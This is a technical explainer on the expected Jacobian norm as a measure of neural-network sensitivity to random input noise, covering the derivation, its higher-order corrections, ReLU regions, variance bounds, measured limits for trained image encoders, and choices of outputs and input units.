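# The expected Jacobian norm as a measure of a neural network's sensitivity to random input noise

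## What the Jacobian norm measures

The Jacobian norm of a neural network is a number that summarizes how strongly the network's output responds to small changes in its input. People usually want it in order to know how much input noise changes the output. Networks in use rarely receive clean input, because cameras add grain and sensors make errors.

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, treat a trained network as a black box. They add Gaussian noise to the test inputs and define, among other measures, the mean squared difference between the network's outputs on the clean and noisy inputs. This method is simple and works at any noise level, but each result applies only to the noise level tested. The Jacobian norm can be used to calculate the same quantity from the network's derivatives when the noise is small. The average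 squared change in the output is then the noise variance times the squared Jacobian norm, so the same norm can be used for every small noise level. The Jacobian matrix, which contains these derivatives, also shows which changes to the input affect the output most.

### Logits, margins and noise

Here, a network is a function f that takes d numbers and returns C numbers. For example, a network that classifies MNIST, a standard set of grey-scale images of handwritten digits, has d = 784 and C = 10, because each image has 28 × 28 pixels and there are ten possible digits.

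A classifier's C raw output scores are its logits, and its decision is the class with the highest one. To get probabilities, most classifiers pass the logits z₁, …, z_C through the softmax function, which gives class k the probability

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C)).

The softmax function turns logits into positive probabilities that sum to one, and a larger logit gives a larger probability (*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, 2025). For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

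The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest of the other logits, as defined in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017). With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the margin is 1 if the first class is correct and −1 if the second is, so a negative margin means a wrong answer. The Jacobian norm measures how far noise moves the logits, but whether that movement causes a wrong answer also depends on the margin. If noise shifts the vector of logits by a distance r, the gap between any two logits can change by at most √2 · r. A shift of 0.5 therefore cannot overturn a margin of 10, but may well overturn a margin of 0.1.

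The standard assumption is that the noise is isotropic, meaning that each coordinate has mean zero and the same variance σ², and different coordinates are uncorrelated. The usual choice is Gaussian noise with covariance σ²I, where I is the identity matrix, but adding +σ or −σ to each coordinate by independent coin flips also gives isotropic noise. Noise that is small in every coordinate can still be a long vector. Over 784 pixels, isotropic noise with σ = 0.1 has a root-mean-square length of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Isotropic noise is not always the natural choice. For tables whose columns have different units, Levene and Harris scale the noise on each numeric feature by that feature's standard deviation. This noise is isotropic only after each feature is divided by its standard deviation.

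### The input Jacobian

The input Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input coordinate, taken at the input x. It has C rows and d columns. Row i is the gradient of output i, and column j shows how all the outputs respond to input coordinate j. (The word "input" is there because training uses a different set of derivatives, those with respect to the network's weights.) For a small change v in the input,

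f(x + v) ≈ f(x) + J(x)v.

If f is linear, f(x) = Ax + b, the approximation is exact and the Jacobian is A at every input, whatever the constant b. In a real network, J(x) varies with the input. A network of ReLU units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero, is piecewise linear, so its Jacobian is constant within each piece and jumps at the borders.

A two-by-two case is enough to show what there is to measure in such a matrix. Take a linear network with two inputs and two outputs and the Jacobian

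A = [[1, 2], [0, 2]],

where the first row is (1, 2) and the second is (0, 2). Raising the first input by 0.01 raises the first output by 0.01 and leaves the second output alone. Raising the second input by 0.01 raises both outputs by 0.02.

The Frobenius norm of a matrix A, written ‖A‖_F, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Here the squares are 1, 4, 0 and 4, which sum to 9, so the Frobenius norm is 3. Isotropic noise with σ = 0.01 on the two inputs moves the output by a root-mean-square distance of 3 × 0.01 = 0.03.

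That figure doesn't show how much the output change varies with the direction of the input change. An input change of length 1 along roughly (0.26, 0.97) produces the largest output change, of length 2.92. An input change of the same length at right angles to it, along (0.97, −0.26), produces the smallest, of length 0.68. These two stretching factors are the singular values of A. Their squares, about 8.53 and 0.47, again sum to 9, because the squared Frobenius norm of any matrix equals the sum of its squared singular values.

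The largest singular value, 2.92, is the spectral norm, the greatest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. It is the relevant measure when an adversary chooses the direction of the change. Random noise has no preferred direction, so its effect depends on every singular value, and the relevant measure is the Frobenius norm, which combines them all.

The ratio of the two squared norms is the stable rank:

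stable rank = ‖A‖_F² / ‖A‖₂²,

with ‖A‖₂ for the spectral norm. For A it is 9 / 8.53, or about 1.05, which means that almost all of the sensitivity lies along a single direction. Compare a matrix with 2.12 in both diagonal places and zeros elsewhere. Its Frobenius norm is also 3, but it stretches every vector by 2.12, so its stable rank is 2. Isotropic noise produces the same average squared output change through both matrices. An adversary with a fixed budget does nearly 40% more damage through A.

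Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, show that the stable rank of a non-zero matrix lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, which counts the non-zero singular values. The stable rank can be much smaller than the rank. In one of their examples, each singular value is half the one before it, and the stable rank never exceeds 4/3, however large the matrix and its rank. *MSign* (2026), a paper on unstable training in large language models, states that at a fixed Frobenius norm, the spectral norm is inversely proportional to the square root of the stable rank, so the largest singular value is smaller when the singular values are more evenly spread.

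The Frobenius norm of the Jacobian is at least as large as the spectral norm and at most √r times as large, where r is the Jacobian's rank. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (2016) relies on this relation when it replaces the spectral norm, which is awkward to differentiate, with the Frobenius norm. With ten logits the rank is at most 10, so the Frobenius norm overstates the worst-case stretch by a factor of at most 3.2. With a thousand classes the factor could reach 32.

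### What "expected" averages over

"Expected" in "expected Jacobian norm" refers to an average over inputs, which is needed because the Jacobian J(x) differs from one input to the next. This is separate from the average over noise at a fixed input x, which to first order gives σ²‖J(x)‖_F² and depends on the noise only through its variance σ². Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, average over Gaussian noise at one point to justify the Frobenius norm, then average that norm over test points to get one figure per network.

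The average Jacobian norm depends on which inputs it is taken over. Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2024), in *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity*, distinguish the average over a finite dataset from the expectation over the data distribution. They give the example of a function that is 0 for inputs below 0, rises with slope 1 between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 for larger inputs. If no data points lie between 0 and 1, the average over the dataset is zero, even though the function responds to changes in its input in that interval.

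The average can be taken over the Frobenius norm or over its square. Suppose the norms at five inputs are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16. Their mean is 4. The mean of their squares is 260 / 5 = 52, so their root mean square is about 7.2. The root mean square is never below the mean, and equals it only when all the norms are equal. The variance of the five norms is 52 − 4² = 36.

The mean square of the norm is the right average for predicting the effect of noise, since the formula at each input contains the squared norm. With σ = 0.1, the average squared output change over the five inputs is 0.01 × 52 = 0.52. Squaring the mean norm instead would give 0.16, less than a third of that. However, one input contributes 256 of the 260 in the sum of squared norms, and neither average describes a typical input well, since its norm is 1.

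Novak and colleagues average the norm, while Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, average its square, so their published figures cannot be compared directly, even if their methods otherwise match. The five-point example is plausible, since Novak and colleagues found some misclassified test points at which the norm was many orders of magnitude smaller than at correctly classified ones.

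### Multiplying by the Jacobian without building it

Dherin and colleagues consider networks with 150,528 inputs and 1,000 outputs, for which the input Jacobian at a single image has about 150 million entries. Most uses need only the product of this matrix with a vector, which automatic differentiation computes directly, without the individual entries. Machine-learning software uses automatic differentiation to compute the derivatives of a program, exact up to rounding error, by applying the chain rule to the program's elementary steps.

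The Jacobian can be multiplied by a vector on either side. Radul, Paszke and colleagues (2022), in *You Only Linearize Once*, describe the Jacobian-vector product J(x)v as how the output changes if the input moves a little in the direction v. A network is a chain of layers, so by the chain rule its Jacobian is the product of the layers' Jacobians. The software therefore starts with v at the input and carries it forward one layer at a time, alongside the ordinary computation. It stores only a vector at each stage, not the full matrix.

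The vector-Jacobian product uᵀJ(x) is the gradient, with respect to the input, of a weighted sum of the outputs, where u gives the weight of each output. To compute it, the software runs the network forward and stores intermediate values, then works back from the last layer to the first. Backpropagation, the standard way to train a network, applies the same procedure to a single output, the loss, but takes derivatives with respect to the network's weights.

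With the matrix A from before, v = (1, 1) gives Av = (3, 2), and u = (1, 1) gives uᵀA = (1, 4). Multiplying a matrix on the right by a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere gives one column, and multiplying it on the left by such a vector gives one row. The whole Jacobian can therefore be computed with one forward pass for each input or one reverse pass for each output, as the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) explains. For an MNIST classifier, that takes 784 forward passes or 10 reverse passes.

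### What people use it for

One use of the norm is to judge how a model will cope with noise. In *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency*, An, Wu and colleagues (2026) study world models, which are networks that predict the results of a sequence of actions from camera images. They used Jacobian-vector products to estimate the squared Frobenius norm for the entire path from image to multi-step prediction. In all four of their control tasks, the estimate was lower for a model trained on noisy images than for one trained only on clean images. On a block-pushing task, planning under image noise also succeeded more often, rising from 7.2% of the time without noise in training to 86.8% at the best training noise level. The two results are consistent, but An and colleagues caution that the Jacobian describes the model only near the inputs they evaluated and guarantees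 nothing globally.

Researchers also use the norm to compare networks. Novak and colleagues measured it on thousands of image classifiers and found that networks with a smaller average norm tended to have a smaller gap between training and test performance. Dherin and colleagues use the term "geometric complexity" for the mean squared norm of the logit Jacobian over a dataset, and treat it as a measure of how complicated a function the network has learned. *On residual network depth* (2025) uses this measure to track how a network's complexity changes with the scale of its residual branches.

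One can also add the norm to the training loss as a penalty. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) did this for a small image classifier on MNIST in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*. The penalty reduced the unsquared Frobenius norm from 32.9 to 1.1 and barely changed test accuracy, which was 98.9% without it and 99.0% with it.

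## Deriving the expected output change, and how far it holds

To derive the rule that isotropic noise changes the output by σ²‖J(x)‖_F² in mean square, we add a random noise vector δ to a fixed input x and average the squared length of f(x + δ) − f(x) over the noise. This average is hard to calculate for a network but easy for a linear function, so we replace the network with its linear approximation at x, the only step that introduces error.

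### The derivation

Expanding f around x gives

f(x + δ) − f(x) = Jδ + terms of second and higher order in δ,

where J is short for J(x). Drop the higher-order terms. The change in output i is then the sum of J_ij δ_j over the input coordinates j. Squaring that sum and adding up the squares over all outputs gives

‖Jδ‖² = Σ_i Σ_j Σ_k J_ij J_ik δ_j δ_k.

The derivatives are fixed numbers and only the noise is random, so the average is

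E‖Jδ‖² = Σ_i Σ_j Σ_k J_ij J_ik E[δ_j δ_k].

For isotropic noise, E[δ_j δ_k] is σ² when j = k and zero otherwise, or in matrix form E[δδᵀ] = σ²I. Every term with j ≠ k drops out, which leaves

E‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² ≈ σ² Σ_i Σ_j J_ij² = σ²‖J‖_F².

Novak and colleagues give this derivation for deep networks. Their ε is the variance of the noise, not its standard deviation, so their result is ε‖J‖_F² rather than ε²‖J‖_F². Their J is the Jacobian of the softmax probabilities, so the result describes the change in the probabilities, not the logits, but the algebra is the same for any differentiable output. In the world models of An and colleagues, J is the product of two Jacobians, one for the image encoder and one for the network that predicts future states.

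The derivation assumes only that the noise is isotropic, meaning that it has zero mean and uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance. The noise need not be Gaussian or have independent coordinates. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the same identity in a proof, with a vector r whose entries are randomly +1 or −1, so that ‖J‖_F² = E‖Jr‖².

Noise with a non-zero mean μ adds ‖Jμ‖² to the result. This term can be larger than the contribution from the noise's variance. For the matrix A = [[1, 2], [0, 2]] from the previous section, zero-mean noise with σ = 0.01 on each input produces a mean squared change of 0.0009. Adding a constant offset of 0.01 to both inputs moves the output by (0.03, 0.02), which adds another 0.0013.

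### Unequal, correlated and fixed-length noise

If the noise has mean zero and a general covariance matrix Σ, the same steps give

E‖Jδ‖² = tr(JΣJᵀ),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. To see this, write ‖Jδ‖² as tr(JδδᵀJᵀ) and replace δδᵀ with its average, Σ. With Σ = σ²I the result is σ²‖J‖_F² again.

When the noise coordinates are uncorrelated but have different variances, the trace is the sum of each input coordinate's variance times the squared length of its column in J. The columns of A have squared lengths 1 and 8, so noise on the second input adds eight times as much to the trace as noise of the same variance on the first.

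Correlation between the input errors can raise or lower the mean squared output change. Suppose both inputs of A have noise of variance σ² with correlation ρ. The mean squared change is then (9 + 4ρ)σ², which ranges from 5σ² when the two errors are always opposite (ρ = −1) to 13σ² when they are always equal (ρ = 1). The Frobenius norm gives 9σ² in every case. The isotropic formula may therefore be wrong for a camera whose neighbouring pixels share their errors, even when the noise is tiny and the network is exactly linear.

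Measurement scientists also use this formula to calculate how errors in instrument readings affect a quantity computed from them. Wang and Iyer note in *On Higher Order Corrections for Propagating Uncertainties* that the field's standard reference, the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, recommends a first-order Taylor expansion for this. A supplement from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2011) extends the method to calculations with several outputs.

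Some experiments use noise of a fixed length r in a random direction instead of a fixed variance per coordinate. Write δ = ru, where u is a vector of length 1 that points in every direction with equal probability. The d squared coordinates of u sum to 1 and have equal averages, so each averages 1/d. The products of different coordinates average to zero by symmetry. Hence E[uuᵀ] = I/d, and

E‖Jδ‖² = r²‖J‖_F² / d.

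A random step of length r is isotropic noise with σ = r/√d. For a 784-pixel MNIST image, a random step of length 2.8 has the same first-order effect as noise with σ = 0.1 on each pixel.

### The next term for Gaussian noise

How large is the error from dropping the higher-order terms? For a smooth function, it is possible to calculate the leading part. Take a single output first. Let ∇f be its gradient and H its Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives. To third order the change is

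∇f·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + (1/6) Σ_i Σ_j Σ_k T_ijk δ_i δ_j δ_k,

where T_ijk are the third derivatives. Squaring this produces (∇f·δ)², which gave the original formula, and then products of three, four and more noise coordinates.

The products of three coordinates average to zero, because Gaussian noise takes the values δ and −δ with equal probability and such products change sign between the two. Two kinds of product contain four coordinates. The squared Hessian term, ¼(δᵀHδ)², averages to σ⁴ times ¼(tr H)² + ½‖H‖_F². The gradient term times the third-derivative term averages to σ⁴ times ∇f·∇(tr H). Adding up over the outputs gives

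E‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² ≈ σ²‖J‖_F² + σ⁴ Σ_outputs [¼(tr H)² + ½‖H‖_F² + ∇f·∇(tr H)].

We can check the general formula on f(x) = x². Noise changes the output by 2xδ + δ², whose exact mean square is 4x²σ² + 3σ⁴, since δ³ averages to 0 and δ⁴ to 3σ⁴. In the formula, J = 2x gives the 4x²σ² term. The Hessian is 2 and the third derivative is zero, so the bracket is ¼ × 4 + ½ × 4 = 3, which matches the coefficient of σ⁴.

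At x = 1 and σ = 0.1, the correction raises the result only slightly, from 0.04 to 0.0403. With σ = 1, it raises the result from 4 to 7. At x = 0 the slope is zero, so the first-order formula gives no change and the entire result comes from the correction. A function can therefore have a small Jacobian norm at an input and still respond substantially to noise if it curves there.

The correction can also be negative. Tanh, which some networks use in place of ReLU, has slope 1 at zero and flattens on both sides. Its second derivative at zero is 0 and its third is −2, so the expansion is σ² − 2σ⁴. Noise pushes the input into the flatter parts of the curve, so the output moves less than it would if the slope stayed at 1.

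The correction depends on the shape of the noise as well as its variance. If δ is +σ or −σ with equal probability, δ⁴ is always σ⁴, and the exact expected squared change in x² is 4x²σ² + σ⁴. Gaussian noise with the same variance has the same first-order term, but its correction is three times as large, 3σ⁴.

The terms in the bracket correspond to two effects of noise. It scatters the output around its average, and where the function curves, it also moves that average away from the clean output. To this order, the average moves by ½σ² tr H, whose square is ¼σ⁴(tr H)². The other two terms correct the variance.

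The measurement guide's main text gave the correction to the variance without mentioning the shift of the average, although some of its worked examples included the shift, as Bich (2025) explains in *Motivation for AMENDMENT 1 to JCGM 100:2008 (GUM:1995 with minor corrections)*. A draft amendment, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2025), adds the missing term. The term matters in one of the guide's examples, where an instrument measures the height of a column of liquid along an axis that may lean from the vertical by a small angle β, so the true height is the reading times cos β. The cosine has zero slope at β = 0, so a first-order calculation finds no error, but a lean in either direction makes the reading too large. If β has a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, the true height is on average about 0.5% below the reading.

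### Linear regions in ReLU networks

The fourth-order correction does not help with a ReLU network. The network is linear within each region of input space, so its second derivatives are zero inside a region and undefined on the borders. The correction is therefore zero at almost every input, even though the first-order formula can still be badly wrong.

Within the region that contains x, the equation f(x + δ) = f(x) + Jδ is exact, whatever the size of δ. All the error comes from noise that carries the input across a border into another region:

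error = E[(‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² − ‖Jδ‖²) · c(δ)],

where c(δ) is 1 if x + δ lies in a different region and 0 if it lies in the same one.

Novak and colleagues detect a crossing by assigning each ReLU unit a 1 if its input is positive and a 0 if it is negative. The resulting string of digits identifies the region, and a changed digit means the input has crossed a border. They count these changes along paths through input space as a second measure of sensitivity, alongside the Jacobian norm. The norm measures the slope within a region, and the count is a rough substitute for curvature, since the slope of such a network can change only at a border.

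The linear approximation stays accurate across a border if J is nearly the same on both sides. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Zhang and Wu, who found that the gradient changes little between neighbouring regions. The error becomes large only if J changes sharply at a border or if many small changes add up.

A network with two units shows the sharp kind. Let

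f(x) = W·ReLU(x), with W = [[3, 10], [4, −10]] and x = (2, −0.5).

The first unit receives 2 and is active. The second receives −0.5 and is inactive, so its output is zero and stays zero under small changes. The Jacobian at x is W with its second column set to zero:

J = [[3, 0], [4, 0]], and ‖J‖_F² = 9 + 16 = 25.

At σ = 0.1 the formula gives 0.01 × 25 = 0.25. The second unit switches on only if the noise on its input exceeds 0.5, or five standard deviations, which happens about three times in ten million. The formula is accurate to better than one part in a million.

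At σ = 1 the formula gives 25, but the true mean squared change is 65.9. Noise now switches the second unit on 31% of the time, and the Jacobian at x omits that unit's larger weights, 10 and −10. The first unit contributes 24.0 to the total, close to the formula's 25, and the second contributes nearly all the rest.

Changing the second input from −0.5 to 0.5 makes both units active, so J equals W and the squared norm is 9 + 16 + 100 + 100 = 225. At σ = 1 the true mean squared change is 142.5, so the formula now overestimates it. Noise often switches the second unit off, and once it is off, further movement in the same direction has no effect.

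The two errors partly cancel in an average over inputs. With one input of each kind, the formula gives an average of 125, against a true average of 104.2. That is 20% too high, compared with 62% too low at one input and 58% too high at the other. The formula may therefore predict the average effect of noise over a test set better than the effect on a single input. This isn't guaranteed, because the errors cancel only if the test set has inputs on both sides of the border.

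A real network also has many more units than the two in the example. The error in the example is negligible until σ approaches the distance to the nearest border, and then it grows quickly. When a network has many thousands of units, some are likely to be close to switching at almost any input, so noise of almost any size crosses some borders.

### Bounds that hold at any noise level

For Gaussian noise there are limits on the output's variance that don't require the noise to be small. They concern the variance and not the mean squared change, and the two differ by the shift of the average:

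E‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² = total variance + ‖E f(x + δ) − f(x)‖².

The total variance is the sum of the variances of the outputs. It measures how far the noisy outputs scatter around their own average, wherever that average lies. It satisfies

σ²‖E J(x + δ)‖_F² ≤ total variance ≤ σ² E‖J(x + δ)‖_F².

Both limits use the Jacobian at the noisy inputs x + δ, not at x. The lower limit uses the squared norm of the Jacobian's average over the noise, and the upper limit uses the average of its squared norm.

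The reason is easiest to see with one input and one output. Write δ = σg, where g is Gaussian with variance 1, and express the output as a sum

f(x + σg) = c₀ + c₁h₁(g) + c₂h₂(g) + c₃h₃(g) + …,

where h_k is a polynomial of degree k, scaled so that h_k(g) has variance 1, and different polynomials are uncorrelated. (These are the Hermite polynomials.) The variance of the output is then c₁² + c₂² + c₃² + …. Differentiating h_k gives √k times h_(k−1), so the average squared slope with respect to g is c₁² + 2c₂² + 3c₃² + …, which can't be smaller than the variance. The square of the average slope is c₁² alone, which can't be larger.

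With f(x) = x², the coefficients are c₁ = 2xσ and c₂ = √2·σ². The variance is 4x²σ² + 2σ⁴, halfway between the limits 4x²σ² and 4x²σ² + 4σ⁴. Noise also raises the average output by σ². Adding the square of that shift to the variance gives the 4x²σ² + 3σ⁴ found earlier.

The upper limit is the Gaussian Poincaré inequality. *A Note on an Inequality Involving the Normal Distribution* (Chernoff, 1981) proves the one-dimensional case by this expansion and shows that the two sides are equal only for linear functions. *On Upper and Lower Bounds for the Variance of a Function* (Cacoullos, 1982) credits Chen with a different proof and the extension to several Gaussian variables. It also derives lower bounds from a variation of the Cramér–Rao inequality, and finds similar upper bounds for other distributions. For a network with C outputs, one applies the inequality to each output and adds the results.

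*Lecture Notes on "Random Matrices"* (2020) stresses that the inequality holds with the same constant, 1, in any number of dimensions, so the bound doesn't loosen merely because an image has more pixels. The version in those notes is for continuously differentiable functions, which excludes ReLU networks, but Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, extend it to Lipschitz functions, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Every ReLU network is such a function. *Central limit theorems for conic intrinsic volumes and Wiener chaos analysis* (2026) requires only that the function and its generalised derivatives have finite mean squares. It applies the inequality to a function built from the projection onto a convex cone, which sends each point to the nearest point of the cone. A layer of ReLU units is such a projection, since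 setting negative entries to zero gives the nearest vector without negative entries.

For the two-unit network at x = (2, −0.5), the exact values are as follows.

| σ | First-order formula | True mean squared change | Total variance | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 6.25 | 10.0 | 9.67 | 7.51 | 14.2 |
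| 1 | 25 | 65.9 | 58.1 | 42.9 | 86.1 |

At σ = 0.5 and σ = 1, the first-order formula gives a value below the lower limit because it uses only the Jacobian at the clean input, where the second unit is off. Both limits account for the noisy inputs at which that unit is on.

The limits differ by σ² times the sum of the variances of the Jacobian's entries under the noise. If the Jacobian hardly varies across noisy copies of the input, the limits nearly coincide and give a close estimate of the output variance. At σ = 1 in the table, they are 43.2 apart because the second column of J is (10, −10) for some noise vectors and zero for others.

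The mean squared change can be much larger than the upper limit, which applies only to the variance. In the two-unit network, the squared shift of the average output adds only 7.8 to the variance of 58.1, and the total stays under the limit. For the sum of squares f(x) = x₁² + … + x_d² at x = 0, noise in any coordinate can only increase the output, so the increases add up across coordinates instead of cancelling. The variance is 2dσ⁴ and the upper limit is 4dσ⁴, but the squared shift is d²σ⁴. With d = 784, the mean squared change is almost 200 times the upper limit.

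Someone who wants to know how far noisy outputs stray from the clean output, as Levene and Harris do, needs the mean squared change. The variance is enough for measuring how much the output fluctuates between noisy readings of the same scene.

### How small the noise has to be for trained image encoders

These calculations don't determine how large the noise can be before the formula fails for a particular trained network. Szymkowiak and colleagues measured this for seven image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. They used 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each image, they calculated the full Jacobian of the embedding, moved the image a fixed distance r in 2,048 random directions, and divided the actual mean squared change in the embedding by the formula's prediction, r²‖J‖_F²/d. A ratio of 1 means the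 formula is exact.

Distances are in grey levels, where one grey level is a root-mean-square change of 1/255 of the pixel range. For the median image, the table gives the noise level at which the ratio first left each of two tolerance bands. The 10% band runs from 0.9 to 1.11, and the wider one from 0.5 to 2.

| Encoder | Training | Wrong by 10% (grey levels) | Wrong by a factor of 2 (grey levels) |
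|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | images with text | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| ConvNeXt-T | labelled images | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-T | images only | 0.15 | 1.01 |
| ViT-S/16 | labelled images | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | images with text | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | images only | 0.31 | 1.25 |
| ResNet-50 | labelled images | 0.39 | 6.50 |

These are very small amounts of noise. Rounding pixel values to whole grey levels, as ordinary 8-bit image files do, introduces a root-mean-square error of about 0.29 grey levels. For five of the seven encoders, the formula is wrong by 10% before the noise reaches that level. Noise with σ = 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 is 25.5 grey levels, about 65 times the limit for ResNet-50, which has the highest limit of the seven.

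For these encoders, the formula usually understates the effect of faint noise and overstates the effect of strong noise. The median ratio of the true change to the predicted change peaks at between 0.66 and 3.7 grey levels of noise, depending on the encoder. The peak ranges from 1.3 for ResNet-50 to 8.0 for CLIP. The ratio then falls below 1 at between about 4 and 20 grey levels.

To explain this, Szymkowiak and colleagues followed four encoders along the straight line from the clean image to the noisy one. The total change in the embedding is the sum of many small steps, each determined by the Jacobian at that point on the line. The steps grow longer away from the clean image, and their mean squared length peaked at 2.3 to 6.3 times its starting value. But they also change direction, so they partly cancel. The growth in length outweighs this cancellation at low noise but is outweighed by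 it at high noise.

The Jacobian at the clean image also leaves out most input dimensions. ResNet-50 maps 150,528 inputs to an embedding of 2,048 numbers, so the linear approximation gives no change for movements within a subspace containing at least 98.6% of the input dimensions. When Szymkowiak and colleagues moved images only within that subspace, the embedding still changed. In most images, the response reached the level the formula gives for a typical random direction when the perturbation was around one grey level. Similarly, the inactive unit in the two-unit network has a zero column in the Jacobian, but enough noise switches it on.

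Training shortened the formula's range in two of the three architectures tested both trained and untrained. With random weights, the formula stayed within 10% up to 13.8 grey levels for ConvNeXt-T and 7.0 for ViT-S/16, compared with 0.12 and 0.18 after training. For ResNet-50, the range was already only 0.29 with random weights. The training labels also mattered. The true change rose more than 10% above the formula in 85% of test images when a smaller network was trained on correct labels, but in none when the same network was trained on shuffled labels. The effect persisted in encoders that were trained on correct labels and then fine-tuned on shuffled ones.

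The results for adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to mislead it, show a limit to using the norm as a score. Across versions of ResNet-50 with increasingly strong adversarial training, the median of ‖J‖_F²/d fell by a factor of about 1,700. The noise level at which the linear approximation failed, judged by errors in both the size and direction of the change, stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 grey levels. Above that level, the formula became far less accurate. In the most strongly trained version, the true mean squared change at 37 grey levels was 658 times what the formula gives, whereas without adversarial training the ratio peaked at 2.6. A 1,700-fold drop in the squared norm is therefore not evidence that sensitivity to noise of ordinary strength fell by as much. Szymkowiak and colleagues did not test networks trained with a Jacobian penalty, which lowers the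 same quantity directly, so whether the formula fails in the same way for those networks is an open question.

These measurements are for large encoders of photographs, and the limits could be quite different for a small digit classifier or a network for tabular data. It is easy to repeat the check on any network by adding noise at the level of interest, averaging the squared output changes, and dividing the average by σ²‖J‖_F². Szymkowiak and colleagues use every noise vector δ together with its opposite, −δ. The products of three noise coordinates then cancel exactly within each pair, whereas in a finite sample of unpaired vectors they leave a random error. The noise shouldn't be too small, because rounding errors do not shrink with it and at very low noise levels they obscure the change in the output.

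## Choosing the outputs, the input units and the test points

The Jacobian norm of a network depends on which outputs we differentiate, what units the input is in, and which inputs we average over. Each choice can change the norm of the same network by a large factor, so two published norms are comparable only if all three choices match.

### Logits or probabilities

A classifier's outputs can be its logits or the softmax probabilities computed from them. Write J for the logit Jacobian and p for the vector of probabilities. A small rise in logit j changes p_j at the rate p_j(1 − p_j) and every other p_i at the rate −p_i p_j. In matrix form these rates are diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. By the chain rule, the probability Jacobian is

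(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J.

The case of two classes shows what the extra factor does. Let p now be the probability of the correct class, and let g be the gradient of the gap between the two logits. The probability Jacobian has the rows p(1 − p)g and −p(1 − p)g, so its Frobenius norm is

√2 · p(1 − p)‖g‖.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. With the same g, the probability norm is therefore about 25 times smaller for a confident answer than for an even split. It is just as small at p = 0.01, where the network is confident and wrong, so a small norm doesn't show whether a confident answer is correct.

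It can also understate the risk from noise. Suppose p = 0.99, ‖g‖ = 20 and σ = 0.1, and the logits are exactly linear in the input. The logit gap is 4.6, and noise moves it with a standard deviation of 2, which changes the answer about 1% of the time. For the probability of either class, the first-order formula gives a root-mean-square change of 0.02. The true value is 0.10, because rare large movements take the logit gap out of the flat part of the softmax curve.

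Logits don't flatten out in this way, and we can compare their movement directly with the margin. However, their scale is arbitrary. Multiplying all the logits by 10 changes no predicted label but multiplies the logit norm by 10. With two classes, it also raises the probability norm about eightfold if the logit gap starts at 0.1, but lowers it by a factor of about 430 if the gap starts at 1. Dividing the logit norm by the margin removes the effect of scale, since both grow by the same factor.

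The logit norm also includes movement that has no effect on the decision. If an input change raises every logit by the same amount, the probabilities and the margin don't change. Subtracting the average row of the logit Jacobian from each row removes this shared movement, and should be done first when the decision is what matters. For example, if the logit Jacobian is the earlier matrix A = [[1, 2], [0, 2]], its norm is 3, but the second input always moves both logits equally. Subtracting the average row, (0.5, 2), leaves the rows (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), which have a norm of 0.71.

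Novak and colleagues used probabilities as the outputs. They report in a footnote that the norm of the logit Jacobian predicted test performance less well, but give no figures. An appendix suggests a reason. They assume that the gradients of all the logits have about the same length at every input, and their algebra also requires these gradients to be at right angles to each other. Under these conditions, the length of the correct class's row of the probability Jacobian is proportional to p(1 − p), to within a factor of 1.34 for ten classes, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. The norms they measured on 1,000 test images, for one network trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR10, followed this curve.

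If the logit gradients vary so little, most of the variation in the probability norm comes from the network's confidence. Some of the norm's success in predicting test performance may then come from reflecting low confidence on test images rather than sensitivity to noise. Dherin and colleagues used logits for geometric complexity, and Hoffman and colleagues used them for their penalty. The logit norm, together with the margin, is better for predicting whether noise will change a label. The probability norm suits someone who acts on the probabilities themselves and expects only very faint noise.

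### The units of the input

Most image pipelines subtract a mean m from each pixel and divide by a scale s, so the network receives x′ = (x − m)/s. One unit of x′ is s units of x, so the Jacobian with respect to x′ is s times the Jacobian with respect to x. The noise level changes from σ to σ/s. Their product, which gives the size of the output change, stays the same. Subtracting the mean affects neither the Jacobian nor the noise level.

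For MNIST, the usual scale is 0.3081, the standard deviation of the pixels when they run from 0 to 1. Here is one network and one noise level in three sets of units:

| Pixel units | Jacobian norm | Noise level σ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Divided by 0.3081 | 3.08 | 0.325 | 1 |
| Grey levels, 0 to 255 | 0.039 | 25.5 | 1 |

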